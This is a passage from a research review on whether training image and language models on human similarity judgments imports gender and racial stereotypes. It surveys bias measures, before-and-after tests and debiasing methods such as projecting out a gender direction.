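Research on larger language models is also divided. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that, across only five models, a variant of the WEAT correlated strongly with bias in a task based on people's biographies. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined another measure of bias inside a model, which earlier research had found to predict bias on the same task. The measure predicted bias when researchers calculated it on the task's own data, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation when they used different data.

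Association scores can also be high for the wrong reasons. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a mathematical proof that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) calculated WEAT scores from social media posts in different metropolitan areas. The scores closely tracked several measures of racial hostility in those areas, but only because of how often the names in the test appeared in the posts. They therefore did not necessarily measure what the posts associated with the names.

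However, there is evidence that association scores contain information about people's attitudes. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) used models based on word representations to predict people's attitudes toward thousands of common concepts. Girrbach and colleagues used the same counts of women and men to predict the associations in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion's pictures, and could predict both about equally well. The biases a model encodes and the biases in a system's output can therefore have a common source, though this does not show that changing the encoding would change the pictures.

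These problems are less serious when researchers compare the same model before and after alignment. The frequency of a name in the pretraining data doesn't change, so it can't by itself explain a change in the score. The comparison doesn't resolve the doubts about behavior, though.

### What judgment data could add

Pretraining and judgment datasets probably reflect the same stereotypes. Averaging over many annotators preserves the associations that people share, and Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that models learn shared impressions best. A model trained on captioned images therefore already has the stereotypes most likely to remain in an alignment target, so aligning it to human judgments may add little bias.

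Models trained on fewer captions have more human social biases left to learn from alignment. The CLIP models trained on 80 million images had not picked up human impressions of trustworthiness, and training on human judgments of faces could teach them these impressions. Two of the AligNet students, the image classifier and DINOv2, learned without captions, so we can infer little about their starting biases from the evidence on CLIP.

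Aligning a model to human judgments could strengthen a stereotype it already has. Most of the studies above can't rule this out because they measure whether models and people rank things in the same order. A model could rank 1,004 faces by trustworthiness exactly as people do and still encode only tiny differences in trustworthiness between the faces.

Wan and colleagues compared people and models on the same scale and found that the models gave fewer extreme ratings. If the associations in the models' representations are also weaker than people's, training on human judgments would tend to strengthen them. But a model with strong underlying associations may also avoid extreme ratings because its developers trained it to be cautious.

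In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on part of their human ratings. Its predictions for the remaining descriptions correlated with people's ratings at 0.76, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 without such training. This is only rough evidence of what human judgments can add, because the two are different models and gave their ratings in different ways. The ratings were also directly about gender, unlike similarity judgments of objects.

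Training on human judgments could also weaken a bias if people hold it less strongly than it appears in web data. Captions overrepresent Middle Eastern people in connection with crime, and annotators comparing pictures might make that link less often. The judgments in THINGS are about items such as tools and animals and contain no direct evidence about that link, so training on them would change it only as a side effect.

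To estimate whether alignment will strengthen or weaken a model's bias, researchers could give the model and people the same odd-one-out trials before alignment and compare how strongly each links nurses with women.

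## What tests of aligned models show

Comparing people with a model in this way would predict how alignment will change the model's bias. To test this prediction, researchers would have to measure the same stereotyped association before and after training the model on similarity judgments. No published study appears to have done this. Overall alignment scores can't replace this test, because they can miss social biases. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), which compares image models with text models, warns that both may encode social biases "that aggregate alignment scores cannot reveal".

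None of the closest studies compared a model's stereotype scores before and after training on human judgments. One line of work scored gender stereotypes in models trained on similarity ratings but did not apply the same score to the models before that training. Two other studies compared models before and after training on odd-one-out judgments but did not measure stereotypes.

### Gender in judgments of sentences

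*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers took language models that had already learned from large amounts of text and trained them further on STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning. They then gave the models pairs with a gendered word in one sentence and a profession in the other. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the same kind of sentences and gives a formula, which for nurses would be:

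gap = similarity("a woman is walking", "a nurse is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a nurse is walking")

This is the association score with one sentence representing each group. The 2020 study of gendered correlations summarizes the pattern across professions with a number, r, which should be close to zero in an unbiased model. It reports values from 0.56 to 0.64.

Models trained on human similarity ratings can therefore hold clear gender stereotypes, but the ratings may not have caused them. Language models also pick up such associations from text, and the researchers used different measures before and after the extra training, so comparing the results doesn't show how much the training changed the associations. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) has a similar limitation. It scores occupations in a language model's word embeddings and on the STS-B task, which are also different measures.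 Researchers could solve this problem by calculating the cosines between the same sentences before and after the extra training.

### Training on judgments of social videos

The study with the most social content is *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2026), which trained models on videos of people. Garcia and Isik collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgments of 250 three-second clips, each showing two people interacting. The 245 participants came from a research platform at a US university. Their mean age was 19.5, and 64% were women. Garcia and Isik told them to focus on what the people in the clips were doing.

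Garcia and Isik set aside 50 clips for testing and trained several models on the judgments of the other 200. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones, less than 2% of the total. The training objective has two parts, both based on the distance d between two clips, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. If a participant kept clips i and j together and picked k as the odd one out, the first part is

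max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2)

The loss is zero when k is at least 0.2 farther from i than j is. If j is 0.5 from i and k is 0.6 from i, the order is right but the margin is too small, so the loss is 0.1.

The second part compares whole tables of similarities. Six times in each pass through the data, the procedure takes 24 clips and calculates the correlation between the model's distances and people's. Training then minimizes

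0.7 × triplet loss − β × correlation

where β rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so that training starts with individual choices and gradually gives more weight to the overall arrangement. This turns representational similarity analysis from a way of measuring alignment into a way of producing it.

The table shows the fit to human judgments of the 50 test clips, measured by the squared rank correlation.

| Model | Fit |
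|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, before training | 0.087 |
| V-JEPA 2, after training | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, before training | 0.058 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, trained on the similarity of captions | 0.123 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, after training on human judgments | 0.165 |
| Best text model, given captions of the clips | 0.134 |
| Ceiling set by the reliability of the human judgments | 0.213 |

The best model's score of 0.172 is about 81% of the ceiling. The ceiling is low partly because the test data are sparse. The 368 judgments cover 637 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with fewer than two judgments per covered pair.

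For the control model trained on captions, Garcia and Isik replaced the human choices with those of a text model that compared written descriptions of the clips, and kept the rest of the training the same. The control's fit improved only about 60% as much as that of the V-JEPA 2.1 model trained on human judgments. Garcia and Isik conclude that the gains from human judgments do not come from information that captions already contain.

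In a test of stereotypes, comparing the aligned model with this control would hide any stereotype that both had acquired. The control could acquire stereotypes from the captions, which people wrote, or from the text model's own associations. About a quarter of the captions contain the word "man", and 15% contain "woman".

### Dominance and the people who show it

Garcia and Isik also tested whether their training made social attributes easier to predict from the models. Other people had already rated the clips on five attributes, and the researchers used regression to predict these ratings from a model's representations. After training on the similarity judgments, the predictions improved substantially for valence (how positive the interaction is), arousal (how energetic it is) and dominance (the balance of power between the two people). They improved slightly for intimacy and got slightly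 worse for whether the people were communicating. The caption control showed none of these gains.

Only the regression used the ratings; the alignment training did not. A model can therefore learn what people attend to when they compare social scenes, even if nobody names it. The effect extended to animations of two moving shapes with no faces or bodies. A classifier using V-JEPA 2.1's representations correctly classified the shapes' interaction as friendly, neutral or adversarial in 55% of cases before alignment and 81% afterward.

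This makes it more plausible that gender or race could transfer in the same way. But dominance in these clips is a property of an interaction, and encoding it is not a stereotype. The model would be stereotyping if it linked dominance to a group, for example by encoding a man as more dominant than a woman who behaved identically.

The predictions may have improved because the model became better at recognizing posture and movement or, if the raters tended to see men as more dominant, because it started to use gender as a clue. The shapes have no gender, which suggests that the model learned at least something about behavior. After training, however, V-JEPA 2.1 also attended more to faces, which reveal gender, age and race as well as emotion. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could film a man and a woman in the same interaction twice, with their roles swapped the second time, and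 check whether the predicted dominance follows the role or the gender.

Garcia and Isik did not run a test like this, but they warn that "models that reflect human perception may also inherit human biases" and call for bias analysis with more diverse annotators. They also point out that the human judgments they used reflect mainly Western social norms.

The evidence on faces has a related gap. In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) trained a model on people's choices about which of two edited photographs looked more like the original face. White and Asian participants were more sensitive to skin color in faces from the other group and to facial proportions in faces from their own, so the training data contained a social bias in perception. Huang and colleagues then measured how well the model agreed with people on faces from each group, which does not test for stereotypes. Their data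 could hardly contain a link between a group and a trait, because each question compared versions of one person's face.

### Training on the 66 dimensions

In October 2026, E and colleagues published a method that uses the THINGS dimensions by name. They trained multimodal language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. For each of 80,000 trios of objects, they identified the dimension that mattered most to the human choice, and another language model wrote an explanation based on that dimension's name. The multimodal models then learned to produce the explanation followed by the choice. Training also included about 229,000 examples of general tasks to preserve the models' other abilities.

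On 453,642 new trios, the trained models matched the human choice 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 52% to 55% for the original models when told to reason step by step. The ceiling is about 69%. The explanations seem to improve accuracy. One model scored 56.6% without training, 56.2% when trained on the choices alone, and 59.3% when trained with the explanations.

E and colleagues do not describe removing the feminine and masculine dimensions before training. Without that step, whenever one of these dimensions mattered most, the second model would have received a label such as "feminine (stereotypical)" as the basis for its explanation. The trained model would then have learned to state the stereotype as a reason. In AligNet, by contrast, a stereotype could enter only through the choice probabilities.

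There are probably few such explanations, because few trios contain two feminine objects. If 100 objects score high on the dimension, fewer than 700 of 80,000 random trios would contain two of them. E and colleagues do not report the actual count.

The explanations can also contain associations that played no part in the human choices. Another AI model graded a sample of them and rated 93% as relying on the assigned dimension, but only 73% as factually correct and 55% as free of forced connections. Gender can come up even when the assigned dimension is unrelated to it. One published example compares a corset, bacon and a piggy bank on the basis of food, but the text the model learns also describes the corset as a garment worn by women. That description is fair, but a similar remark about an oven would teach the model a stereotype.

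The researchers tested agreement with human choices, general abilities and similarity to brain activity, but not social bias. The only score with a social element, for recognizing how people in a picture are related, fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. That score measures the models' ability rather than stereotyping.

Because these models generate explanations for their choices, researchers could count how often the explanations mention gender, before and after training, when the models compare objects such as ovens and wrenches. This would be only a first check, since a model's stated reason may differ from what determined its choice.

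### A before-and-after test with human preferences

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran the right kind of comparison on a different kind of human judgment, namely which of two images people prefer. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, they studied video generators tuned with a reward model, which is trained to predict those preferences. They asked for videos of a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or reading, and named the person's ethnicity but not their gender. Three vision-language models then classified the people in the videos as men or women.

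The table shows results for one generator before tuning and after tuning with each of five reward models. The middle column gives each reward model's average score for images of men minus its average score for images of women, in standard deviations.

| Tuning | Reward model's preference for men | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
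| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Reward model built to prefer men | 1.53 | 98% |
| Reward model built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

Tuning strengthened the generator's bias toward men when the reward model preferred men, and weakened it when the reward model preferred women. The last two rows are the best evidence that the judgments caused the change, because Cai and colleagues trained those two reward models on the same pairs of images of men and women but reversed which image was preferred.

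The size of the change is harder to predict. The reward model built to prefer women had a much stronger preference for them than HPSv2.1 did, but tuning with it left slightly more men in the videos than tuning with HPSv2.1.

The results support the expectation that biased judgments can make a model more or less biased, depending on its initial bias, but they do not show that similarity judgments have this effect. Tuning on preferences between images directly rewards some outputs over others, while judgments about which items belong together affect outputs less directly. The researchers also assigned the labels for the last two reward models themselves, so those labels are more one-sided than real annotators' answers would be.

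*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) offers weaker evidence from another kind of label. It links the mistakes of a classifier trained on human annotations to stereotypes about the groups mentioned in the texts. But the study measured those stereotypes in language, so the classifier could have learned them from text rather than from the annotators.

### A test that would decide the question

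AligNet already provides most of what a direct test needs. Researchers would compare four versions of the same student:

- the original student, before any alignment
- a control student, trained for the same time on the answers of the unadjusted teacher (Muttenthaler and colleagues call this version UnaligNet)
- the aligned student, trained on the answers of the teacher adjusted to human judgments
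- a reduced student, trained like the aligned one but with the gender dimensions removed from the human judgments

Researchers would make the reduced student by setting the feminine and masculine dimensions to zero, calculating the choice probabilities for THINGS, fitting the teacher to these, and repeating the other steps unchanged. Removing any dimension alters the training target, so for comparison they should also train a student with two other dimensions removed instead, both unrelated to gender and of similar weight.

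Each student model would need a score for its associations. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the Image Embedding Association Test, which adapts the WEAT to pictures. The test includes 15 ready-made tests on attributes such as gender, race, age and weight, but only about 200 images in total, so a few unusual pictures could distort the results. A larger image set should include as many male nurses as female ones. Otherwise, a high score for nurses might only mean that the model detected the women in the pictures.

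Researchers should also report similarity to women and similarity to men separately. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) did this for a language model before and after training intended to reduce gender bias. The links between professions and words for women changed much more than those between professions and words for men, which a single difference score would not have shown.

The students also need a test on decisions about people. *FACET* (2023) provides 32,000 images of 50,000 people, labeled by roles such as hairdresser and farmer and by perceived gender, skin tone and age. Researchers could train the same simple classifier on each student's representations and compare how often it recognizes male and female hairdressers. For models that answer in text, such as those of E and colleagues, *FairLens* (2026) may be more suitable. It tests whether models make consequential judgments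 about people from their faces alone, when they should decline for lack of evidence.

Stereotype scores from one kind of task can't substitute for scores from another. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) gives the example of a language model that scored 0.16 on question answering and 0.87 on sentence completion. Averaging the two would make the model look moderately biased and hide how strongly it stereotypes when completing sentences.

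### Which results would support import

The total change is the aligned student's score minus the original student's. The part due to the human judgments is the aligned student's score minus the control's, and the part due to the gender dimensions is the aligned student's score minus the reduced student's. The table shows possible results, using invented scores for how strongly each student associates nurses with women.

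| Original | Control | Aligned | Reduced | What the result would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.12 | The judgments imported bias, mostly through the gender dimensions |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 | The judgments imported bias through other dimensions |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | Bias rose because of the teacher or the extra training |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Alignment left the bias unchanged |
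| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | The judgments reduced bias, mostly through the gender dimensions |

The second row is plausible because a dimension such as "tools" may carry part of the masculine stereotype. Results could also be mixed: if the control scored 0.18 and the aligned student 0.14, alignment would have raised the bias overall, but the human judgments would have limited the rise.

The association and decision scores may also diverge. If only the associations became stronger, the model would have imported a stereotype that didn't affect the decisions tested, though it might affect other decisions. If only the decisions became more biased, the association test may have missed the relevant link, or the model may have become worse at recognizing one group for some other reason.

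Researchers should train several copies of each student from different random starting points. The language models in the 2020 study of underspecification matched human similarity ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but models that fit equally well can still differ in their gender gaps. A difference near zero would support a finding of no change only if the margin of error were small enough to rule out a meaningful increase. That finding would apply only to the stereotypes tested, and THINGS contains much more information about gender than about race.

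A similar test on social videos would take fewer resources and perhaps reveal more, because every clip shows people. One of Garcia and Isik's training runs took about 2.5 hours on a single graphics processor, and they are releasing their judgments and trained models. Their data have no ready-made gender dimension to remove, but researchers could record the gender of the people in each clip, estimate how much a match in gender raises the similarity viewers see between two clips, and subtract that amount before training.

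## Ways to remove bias from the judgments or the model

Researchers can try to remove bias by changing the questions they ask or the way they combine people's answers, subtracting the effect of gender from video judgments before training, or changing the trained model or its outputs to users. Remedies applied early usually require new judgments. Later ones work with existing data and models, but by then the bias has mixed with useful information, and removing it may damage that information.

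### Asking a narrower question

The simplest precaution is to choose carefully which items annotators compare. If half the nurses in the photographs are men, annotators who match people only by visible gender won't make nurses more similar to women than to men on average. But balanced photographs don't remove the stereotype itself, because annotators who think of nursing as women's work can still pair a male nurse with a woman. Leaving out people prevents direct links between groups and roles, but the model then learns nothing from the judgments about how to represent people, and objects associated with one gender, such as handbags, can still introduce gender associations.

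Telling annotators to ignore gender may fail, as the instruction to ignore facial expressions did. Telling them what to consider instead may work better. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a horse-drawn cart, a canoe and a dog. The cart is like the canoe if one thinks of vehicles, but like the dog if one thinks of animals, because the picture contains a horse. With a photograph of a deer as context, people's choices made the canoe the odd one out. A model that ignored the context picked the dog instead.

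Their method calculates a table of weights, A, from the context image c and uses it to compare images i and j:

similarity of i and j in context c = xᵢᵀ A xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the images' lists of numbers. In the simplest case, A gives each number its own weight. Suppose the first number stands for animals and the second for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). The deer doubles the first number's weight and halves the second's.

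| Pair | No context | Deer as context |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, cart | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Canoe, cart | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dog, canoe | 0 | 0 |

Taking the context into account improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version that ignored it, and it also helped models that AligNet had already aligned. However, the odd-one-out choices reflect human judgments somewhat indirectly. Annotators saw eight images around a central one and selected the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues then grouped those two with an unselected image and counted the unselected one as the odd one out. People therefore judged that the dog and the cart were like the deer, but did not compare the dog and the cart directly with each other.

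Context could likewise change how much gender affects similarity judgments. A female nurse may seem closer to a female gardener when the context is a picture of a woman, and closer to a male surgeon when it is a hospital. Judgments collected with workplaces as context should therefore give gender less weight. But each new context requires more judgments, and whoever uses the model has to supply a suitable context, because one such as a lipstick could make gender matter more again.

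A narrower question can also leave a stereotype in place. An annotator asked which jobs involve similar work may group nursing with childcare instead of surgery because women often do both. Knowing which properties people are using would help. *Context Matters* (2019) reports that predictions of human similarity judgments improved considerably when researchers projected word embeddings onto 12 features chosen for each context and fitted a weight to each feature. With named features, researchers can see whether gender is among them and set its weight to zero. Born and colleagues' method can reweight any direction in the representation, so its weights are harder to check.

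### Combining different people's answers

Annotators disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they see things differently. *Aligned Machine* (2026) notes that researchers who study human judgment often treat disagreement as a sign that several interpretations are reasonable. If so, averaging the annotators' judgments discards information.

Recruiting annotators from varied groups helps when a bias is common in one group and rare in another. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) cites a finding that conservative annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Adding annotators with other political views would weaken that bias in the pooled ratings.

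Researchers can also model the differences between annotators. A View From Somewhere does this by giving each annotator a weight for every dimension. Zhang and Çöltekin tried to predict how individual annotators would label possible hate speech. They measured success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the posts an annotator labeled hateful and wrongly flags few others.

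| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the majority's labels | 0.415 |
| Separate output for each annotator | 0.608 |
| Uses annotators' combined social attributes | 0.725 |

The comparison is unfair to the first model because it had no information about who was answering. Still, the other two results show that some of the disagreement is predictable. Separate outputs for each annotator require a lot of data from each person, and many annotators had contributed about 20 labels or fewer. Using attributes such as education, politics, age and race lets the model learn from similar people. An earlier study found no benefit from such attributes on one of the same datasets. Zhang and Çöltekin think this was because it used one attribute at a time and also relied on separate outputs.

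A model that predicts how different people would answer doesn't remove bias by itself, but it lets developers choose whose answers count. In Jury Learning, a method that Zhang and Çöltekin describe, the developer sets the demographic makeup of a panel and the model predicts how its members would answer. However, predicting people's opinions from their race, gender and politics can itself be a form of stereotyping.

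### Several consensuses instead of one average

An average can hide opposite opinions, as it did when psychologists pooled ratings of social groups' warmth. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) presents the infinite deep latent construct model for such cases. The model sorts people into groups by their answers and estimates a separate consensus for each group. "Infinite" means that researchers don't have to fix the number of groups in advance.

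In simplified form, the model assumes that

consensus of a group on an item = embedding of the item · weights of the group

answer of a person = a × (consensus of the person's group + error) + b

The embedding comes from an existing neural network, so the model can estimate a group's view of items that nobody has rated. The numbers a and b describe how a person uses the scale, for example by avoiding its ends or giving high ratings to everything. The typical size of the error is the item's difficulty divided by the person's competence. The model estimates all of these together, which Gürkan and Suchow compare to grading a test while working out the answer key.

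Researchers tested this consensus model on judgments of risks, healthy food, leadership and humor, and on first impressions of faces. It predicted the degree of consensus better than earlier models and worked with few answers per person. It uses ratings, so researchers would have to adapt it to odd-one-out choices.

The model infers that people are competent if they agree with their group's consensus, which is a problem for removing stereotypes. If nearly everyone in a group accepts a stereotype, the model will rate the few who reject it as less competent and give their answers less weight, unless there are enough of them, answering consistently enough, for it to identify a second group.

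### When everyone shares the stereotype

Neither diversity nor better pooling can remove a bias that all the annotators share. Suppose annotators from three countries pair a nurse with a woman instead of a man in 68%, 70% and 72% of trials. The target will lie between 68% and 72% no matter how researchers weight the countries. More annotators will only make the estimate more precise.

This is likely with familiar stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that gender stereotypes have much in common across cultures, despite some variation. Recruiting people who reject a stereotype may not help either, because they still know it. To get below 68% in this example, someone has to decide that the judgments are wrong and change the target.

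### Changing the target

Researchers can reduce bias directly by scaling down the feminine dimension in THINGS. Before calculating the choice probabilities, they can multiply the product of two objects' values on that dimension by a number γ between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with an oven, a wrench and a lipstick, halving the product (γ = 0.5) reduces the chance of pairing the oven with the lipstick from 42% to 31%, and removing it (γ = 0) reduces the chance to 21%.

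Deleting the feminine dimension requires no new judgments and would probably have little effect on overall accuracy, because the dimension matters in few trios. But it also discards legitimate information. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) argue in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* that "beard" should stay close to words for men and "bikini" close to words for women, because a recommendation system, for example, could use this. A corset's score on the feminine dimension is the same kind of information, and deleting the dimension removes it along with the oven's stereotypical score.

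"Gender-Preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings" divides words into four sets: feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotyped. A similar division of the THINGS objects would let researchers keep the corset's femininity score and set the oven's, which reflects a stereotype, to zero. Someone would have to classify all 1,854 objects, and people would disagree about many of them, such as lipstick.

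Another option is to balance the judgments. Kaneko and Bollegala found stereotypes in the collections of human similarity ratings that researchers use to test word embeddings. In one, people rated "sexy" more similar to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy". In several, "soldier" appeared with masculine words but never with feminine ones. Kaneko and Bollegala added a counterpart for each gendered pair and gave it the same rating, so that "baby" and "father" got the score people had given to "baby" and "mother". This added only 122 pairs to a collection of 3,000 pairs.

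Collecting new ratings was the preferred option but was judged too costly, so the copied ratings are a guess at what an unbiased person would say. Copying also goes wrong when the difference is part of a word's meaning. For example, "pregnant" shouldn't be as close to "man" as it is to "woman".

All of these changes can miss stereotypes stored elsewhere, such as a masculine association in the dimension for tools. They also leave much of what the model learned earlier intact. A corrected target can keep alignment from adding a stereotype, but the penalties that preserve the model's original similarities may also preserve stereotypes it learned from captions. Removing those stereotypes requires changing the model's representations directly.

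### Projecting out a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the best-known method in 2016. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and calculated the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. A single direction explained most of the variation in these differences. They called it the gender direction, g, and scaled it to length 1. To neutralize a word w, they removed the part of it that lies along g:

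w′ = w − (w·g)g

They then rescaled the result to length 1. Suppose that g is (1, 0, 0), the second number represents caring for people and the third represents machines. "Nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8, 0), so w·g is 0.6 and

w′ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) − 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.8, 0)

which becomes (0, 1, 0) after rescaling. If "woman" is at (1, 0, 0) and "man" at (−1, 0, 0), the association score of "nurse" falls from 1.2 to 0.

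The method shouldn't neutralize words like "mother", so it needs a list of words that are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues selected 218 from dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find more, for a total of 6,449 out of 3 million words and phrases. If the classifier mistakes a stereotyped word for a definitional one, the word keeps its bias.

An optional second step makes each neutral word equally close to both members of a pair, so that "babysit" is no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". This also erases real differences in usage. For example, "grandfather" can be a verb meaning to exempt existing cases from a regulation, a sense that "grandmother" lacks. A softer version of the method preserves more of these differences but removes less bias.

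Crowdworkers judged whether the embedding's top 150 analogies of the form "he is to *x* as she is to *y*" were stereotyped. Most of the workers judging an analogy considered it stereotyped in 19% of cases before the change and 6% afterward. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited one completed it with "physician".

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, tested whether the softer version also works on words it was not fitted to. They fitted it to 350 words that crowdworkers considered stereotyped and tested it on 88 others. The variance of the test words along the line from "he" to "she" fell from 0.02 to 0.001, while ordinary words hardly moved.

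### Words still cluster by their old bias

The projection removes a word's direct link to "he" and "she", but stereotyped words can still resemble one another. In the invented example, suppose "hairdresser" is at (0.48, 0.8, 0.36) and "engineer" is at (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The cosine between "nurse" and "hairdresser" is 0.93 before the projection and 0.91 after it, while the cosine between "nurse" and "engineer" rises only from −0.36 to 0. Anyone who knows that "hairdresser" was on the feminine side can still guess that "nurse" was too.

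Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens on a large scale. They took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words in the original embedding, leaving out words gendered by definition. Then they used an algorithm to sort the words into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 99.9% accuracy before the projection and 92.5% after.

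Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict whether a word had leaned masculine or feminine before debiasing, and tested it on 4,000 others. Debiasing lowered its accuracy only from 98.3% to 88.9%. Another method, which trains the embedding from scratch and tries to confine gender to one number, worked even less well, leaving the classifier 96.5% accurate. They conclude that such methods mostly hide the bias. They are less worried about words' links to "he" and "she" than about a system that learns from biased hiring data to prefer some stereotyped words and then extends that preference to similar ones.

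Some of this clustering reflects similarity in meaning rather than bias. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so the words "nurse" and "caregiver" should be close even in a society without gender roles. Bolukbasi and colleagues make the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean masculine but are also related in meaning. The clustering experiments can't distinguish bias from this kind of similarity, but they do show that a model can have an association score of zero and still retain information about gender.

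### Removing many directions

Later methods look for the remaining information and remove it too. The method in *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict a word's gender bias, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what is left. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating masculine from feminine words dropped from 100% to 49.3%, about the same as guessing. The words no longer fell into two clusters by gender.

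The method removes only information that a linear classifier can use, so a small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy. A profession's neighbors also still reflected its old bias, with a correlation of 0.852 before the procedure and 0.734 after it.

The researchers also tried the method on a practical task, predicting people's professions from short biographies. With representations from the language model BERT, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with another type of embedding, but a classifier based on simple word counts became slightly more accurate.

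If developers combine such a method with alignment, it would be safer to remove gender information after the last round of training and then test the final model. Once all linear information about gender is gone, a linear map fitted to human judgments can't restore it. But fine-tuning the whole network, as AligNet does with its students, could make gender linearly decodable again from the nonlinear information that remains.

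Researchers now also edit directions inside language models while the models run. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction that represents a person's expertise. They averaged a model's representations of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences a beginner might write. Then they gave three small open models 111 résumés for a computing job and added or subtracted this direction as the models decided whom to hire.

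| Model | Hired with expertise subtracted | Hired without editing | Hired with expertise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 95% | 99% |

The direction affects decisions, which an association score alone can't establish. This experiment did not remove a demographic bias, but it suggests that editing the right direction could change a model's behavior as well as its representations.

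### What debiasing costs in agreement with people

If people's similarity judgments contain stereotypes, removing stereotypes from a model might make it less aligned with people. Several studies have checked this for word embeddings by comparing cosine similarities with human ratings of word pairs. The table shows rank correlations for two standard collections, WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. The first two rows are from Kaneko and Bollegala, and the last is from *Null It Out*, which used the similarity subset of WordSim-353.

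| Method | WordSim-353: before / after | SimLex-999: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of one direction | 0.616 / 0.617 | 0.347 / 0.350 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's method | 0.616 / 0.597 | 0.347 / 0.339 |
| Removal of many directions | 0.695 / 0.799 | 0.373 / 0.489 |

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found almost no change with their own embedding. *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2021), which uses dictionary definitions to decide what to keep, reports better agreement with people in all but one case. The largest loss in the table is 0.019.

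These results are encouraging, but gendered pairs are again too few to affect the overall scores much. Where the ratings are stereotyped, lower agreement with them would be a success.

The large gains from removing many directions surprised the researchers who found them. The researchers suggest that many words in the embedding have a strong gender component that plays no part in human similarity judgments. If so, the embedding relied on gender more than people do, and training it on human judgments would tend to reduce the role of gender. They did not test this explanation. Removing the same number of directions unrelated to gender would show whether the gains have anything to do with gender.

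All of these measurements concern word embeddings. Agreement might fall further for an image model trained on human judgments, because the training would have added whatever gender information helps predict people's choices.

### Training models to avoid stereotyped answers

To reduce bias, developers of language models mostly train them to refuse or give a neutral answer when a question invites a stereotype. This changes a model's outputs, but the stereotyped associations may remain in its representations.

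Fuentes and Mueller found signs of this. They asked models work-related questions and added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income". The phrase often changed how strongly the model represented the user as an expert, but the reading level of its answers barely changed with race or gender. Income affected both measures. The evidence on race and gender is less certain because one caption in the paper reports no significant differences between those groups without specifying the measure.

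Indirect tests measure associations in a model's answers. In an influential test published by Bai and colleagues in 2025, a model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families and writes a name, such as Ben or Julia, next to each. The score is the share of career words paired with the man's name plus the share of family words paired with the woman's name, minus 1. It is 1 if every answer fits the stereotype, 0 if the answers are balanced and −1 if they all go against it. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models such as GPT-4 showed little or no bias when asked directly but significant bias on indirect tests.

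*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2024 and 2025 on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. It compared the models' answers with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
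| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
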